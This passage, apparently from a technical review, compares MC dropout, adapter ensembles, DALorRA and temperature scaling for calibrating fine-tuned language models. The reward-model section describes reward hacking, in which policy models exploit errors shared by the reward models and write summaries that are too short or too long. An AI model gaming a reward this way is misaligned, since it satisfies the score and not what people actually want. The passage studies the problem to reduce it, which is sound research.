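| Llama 2 (Yang), computer science | 34.2 | 33.7 | 30.4 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2 (Wang), ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
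| Llama 2 (Wang), physics | 29.6 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 (Zhang), OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (Zhang), ARC-Challenge | 14.5 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 (Zhang), physics | 38.4 | 33.1 | 26.8 | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.50 |

The ensemble is better calibrated than dropout in every row, but neither method makes the probabilities trustworthy under the larger shifts. Llama 3.1 answered 46.5% of the physics questions correctly with dropout and 44.4% with the ensemble. If both methods were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 80% and 71%, respectively. For comparison with the NLLs in the table, assigning equal probability to all four answers would give an NLL of 1.39.

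The *BLoB* figures should be treated with some caution. Its ensemble had an ECE of 7.6% on ARC-Challenge, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 18.5% for an ensemble with the same base model and number of adapters. The *BLoB* ensemble also had a lower ECE on three of its four shifted sets than on OpenBookQA itself, which is unusual. On the questions used for training, the order of the two methods was reversed, with dropout having a lower ECE than the ensemble on at least five of the six sets. The paper's two results tables give different orders for OpenBookQA.

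The ensemble may have been poorly calibrated on familiar questions because Wang and colleagues averaged the members' logits instead of their probabilities. If one of two members has a logit margin of 4.6 and the other has a margin of zero, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, but averaging the logits gives 0.91. Averaging logits can therefore preserve more of a member's overconfidence, but this doesn't explain why the same ensemble did so well under shift.

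Yang and colleagues also tested a checkpoint ensemble, which averages the last three saved versions of one adapter and so needs only one training run. It reduced average ECE on the six training tasks to about 16%, close to the result with three separate adapters, and it had a lower NLL than the three adapters on all six shifted sets. The paper gives two ECEs for it on OpenBookQA, 12.4% and 10.1%, so the shifted results may come from a different point in training. On RoBERTa, an older and smaller family of language models, the checkpoint ensemble often did much worse than a single model.

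Dropout did much better on the smaller RoBERTa model than on the larger one. It also sometimes beat the ensemble in the earlier tests with DistilBERT, another small model. These successes did not carry over to the Llama models with LoRA dropout. The models differ in size, pretraining and where dropout is applied, and no experiment here separates the effects of these differences.

### Learning which parts of an adapter to drop

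The poor results don't rule out random masks in general. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, DALorRA, also draws random masks and needs only one training run. It places the mask between the two matrices of the adapter:

$$h = W_0a + B\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,Aa$$

An adapter of rank 8 is the sum of eight simple components, and each entry of $z$ switches one of them on or off. If all eight contributed equally to an output, a dropout rate of 0.1 would give a standard deviation of about 12% of the correction, compared with 0.5% when masking 4,096 inputs that contribute equally. DALorRA also learns a separate probability for each component, using nearly the same smooth approximation as Concrete Dropout. This adds only 520 parameters to the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B.

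With ten masks per prediction, DALorRA had a lower ECE than the ensemble on all ten question sets. The table gives the averages, in percent.

| Questions | Single adapter | MC dropout | Ensemble | DALorRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six training tasks | 12.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Four shifted sets | 24.0 | 21.7 | 16.1 | 10.0 |

Zhang and colleagues also tried dropping a fixed number of components at random. The best number varied with the task, and even that number gave worse results than learned probabilities. This suggests that the placement and rate of LoRA dropout limit its usefulness, and that better calibration does not always require separate training runs. However, the method's developers ran the comparison and may have tuned the baselines less.

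*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) offers another way to get several predictions from one training run. The method adds random Gaussian noise to the weights of a finished adapter, using a search to find the largest amount of noise that barely changes performance on a chosen dataset. In the tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it also had a lower average ECE than the ensemble, both on the training tasks and on the shifted sets. Ordinary dropout's low training compute is therefore no longer enough reason to recommend it.

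### Doubts about the standard tests

Samplawski and colleagues argue that the usual question sets reveal little about fine-tuning. In one of their tests, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the model already had nearly all the knowledge the task required. In such cases, the uncertainty methods mostly correct overconfidence on familiar questions, which temperature scaling can also do.

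Their results with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family support this. They used ten dropout passes and ten adapters. The table gives ECE in percent on the tasks used for fine-tuning.

| Model and questions | Single adapter | MC dropout | Ensemble | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ARC-Challenge | 36.3 | 34.8 | 24.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, OpenBookQA | 20.9 | 19.7 | 17.5 | 5.6 |
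| Qwen3-1.7B, ARC-Challenge | 20.0 | 20.0 | 14.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, OpenBookQA | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 4.2 |

Temperature scaling beat both methods by a wide margin with one adapter and one pass. The earlier Llama 2 experiments gave a similar result. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for calibration, temperature scaling had an average ECE of 6.4%, compared with 17.3% for dropout.

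The amount of fine-tuning data matters too. Samplawski and colleagues varied the training set from 160 to 10,234 examples on Winogrande, a set of sentences with a missing word. The Bayesian methods did better with small training sets, but all methods gave similar results with the largest. An engineer with thousands of labelled examples may therefore gain little from dropout or an ensemble on familiar inputs.

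Distribution shift is also harder to define for a pretrained model. A college physics question differs from the elementary science questions used for fine-tuning, but the pretraining data may have included similar material. The usual tests therefore measure a model's calibration on a new task more than its ability to detect inputs unlike any in its training data.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* includes tasks on which models learn more from fine-tuning and shifts are easier to control. In one, a model answers yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and the researchers add increasing noise to the scans. Under heavy noise, a single adapter still gave its wrong answers high confidence, while several Bayesian methods became more uncertain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The test compares entropy on wrong answers with overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that the probabilities remained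 calibrated.

The benchmark also tests active learning, where disagreement between predictions can guide which examples to label. The model matches a plotted curve to one of four equations. It starts with ten labelled examples, and in each round the researchers label the ten with the highest mutual information from a random sample of 1,000, then train a new adapter. Dropout and the ensemble both had a lower NLL than a single adapter that chose examples by its predictive entropy, and the ensemble was among the strongest methods. Dropout performed about as well as BLoB, even though BLoB was far better calibrated in the standard tests.

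This result is more favourable to dropout than that of Foong and colleagues, who found that dropout failed at active learning with small regression networks. But the NLL depends on both which examples a method chose and how well averaging worked on the test set, so the experiment does not show how useful the disagreement between dropout's predictions is on its own.

Program code is another source of realistic shift, because a model may be used on code from a later date, a different project or a new author. *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (2021) defines three types of shift based on real software development and tests uncertainty methods on two classification tasks. Code contains structure that ordinary text lacks, such as logical operations and function calls, so uncertainty methods may rank differently on code than on science questions. The study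 predates today's large code models.

Newer work still uses ordinary dropout and adapter ensembles as baselines. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) again uses ten dropout passes at a rate of 0.1 and ten separately trained adapters. A method that beats these baselines may not beat dropout with a well-tuned rate or an ensemble with separately pretrained members.

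### Errors that come from shared pretraining

An experiment with reward models gives the clearest evidence that a shared pretrained model limits an ensemble. A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers can train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, or generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. Searching for high scores also creates a distribution shift, because it leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

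Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task. They did this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

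The reward models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected than about other answers. When one model picked the best of several answers, models with the same pretraining scored that answer higher on average than models with different pretraining did, because they shared some of the errors that had made it look good. The gap remained with larger models. On two of the tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

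As a language model was trained against one of the reward models, the reward models' rankings of its answers diverged further, especially between reward models with different pretraining.

Fort and colleagues found that separate random starts make image classifiers more diverse. If the random starts come only at the fine-tuning stage, however, the ensemble members still share whatever the pretrained model learned. Ensembling can still help in that case, as fine-tuned image networks formed useful ensembles under several distribution shifts.

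The reward model experiments also compared ensembles of five models that shared pretraining with ensembles of five that were pretrained separately. Both outperformed a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better. One way to use such an ensemble is to subtract the standard deviation of its scores from their mean. If four members score an answer 3 and the fifth scores it −2, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 2 and the final score is 0. If all five wrongly score it 3, the standard deviation is 0 and the final score stays at 3.

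That calculation requires the models' scores to be on the same scale. Training on preferences determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so one model could score them 1 and 2 while another scores them 101 and 102, even though both express the same preference. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores for each prompt close to zero.

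Even separately pretrained ensemble members shared some errors, which language models learned to exploit during training. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Separate pretraining reduces shared errors, but the members still learn from the same preference data.

Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members shared everything except a final linear layer. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that follow-up studies with adapters and with averaged weights varied only the fine-tuning. Such studies can show which fine-tuned ensemble works best, but not how much that ensemble loses because its members share a pretrained model.

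*RewardUQ* (2026) combines adapter ensembles and dropout in one framework for reward models. Its dropout version applies masks just before the layer that computes word probabilities. This is a form of last-layer dropout, so it may lose much of full dropout's benefit.

### Sampling weights and sampling answers

On a multiple-choice question, each dropout pass gives a probability for every possible answer, and these probabilities are easy to average across passes. A free-text answer is a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), and the model usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. It can therefore give different answers to the same question even when its weights don't change.

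Many methods estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree. Samplawski and colleagues point out that these methods capture uncertainty in a model's output but not in its parameters. Dropout and ensembles vary the weights, so they can show whether another model that fits the fine-tuning data would answer differently.

Suppose a model has to give the year of an event. In one case, all ten dropout passes or adapters give 1912 a probability of 0.6 and 1915 a probability of 0.4. In another, six give 1912 a probability of 1 and four give 1915 a probability of 1. Total entropy is the same in both cases, but the passes or adapters disagree only in the second. In that case, repeated answers from a single adapter would always be the same, which would hide the uncertainty.

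Drawing one answer from each adapter does not distinguish the two cases either, because both give a split of about six to four. A team would have to draw several answers from each adapter to tell them apart. Ten answers from each of ten adapters means generating 100 answers to one question, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only ten passes. With dropout, the team would also have to keep the same mask for a whole answer, because if the mask changes at every token, no single set of weights produces the answer.

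Free text also has to be compared by meaning, since "1912" and "in the year 1912" are the same answer. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using TriviaQA, whose questions have short factual answers. They generated answers with different random masks, standardised the text, and used the share that matched exactly as the confidence. DALorRA had an ECE of 5.2% and an AUROC of 82.1% for separating right answers from wrong ones, while BLoB had 4.5% and 81.9%. These scores combine variation between weights with variation between sampled answers. The test included neither ordinary dropout nor an ensemble, so the multiple-choice rankings of those two methods remain untested on free text.

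No direct comparison of MC dropout and deep ensembles on current frontier models appears to be public. The largest models in these dropout tests have about 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can sample repeated answers from a closed model, but they usually cannot turn on dropout or load several adapters. Only the company that controls the weights could run the full comparison, and it would have to pay for several pretraining runs to include a separately pretrained ensemble.
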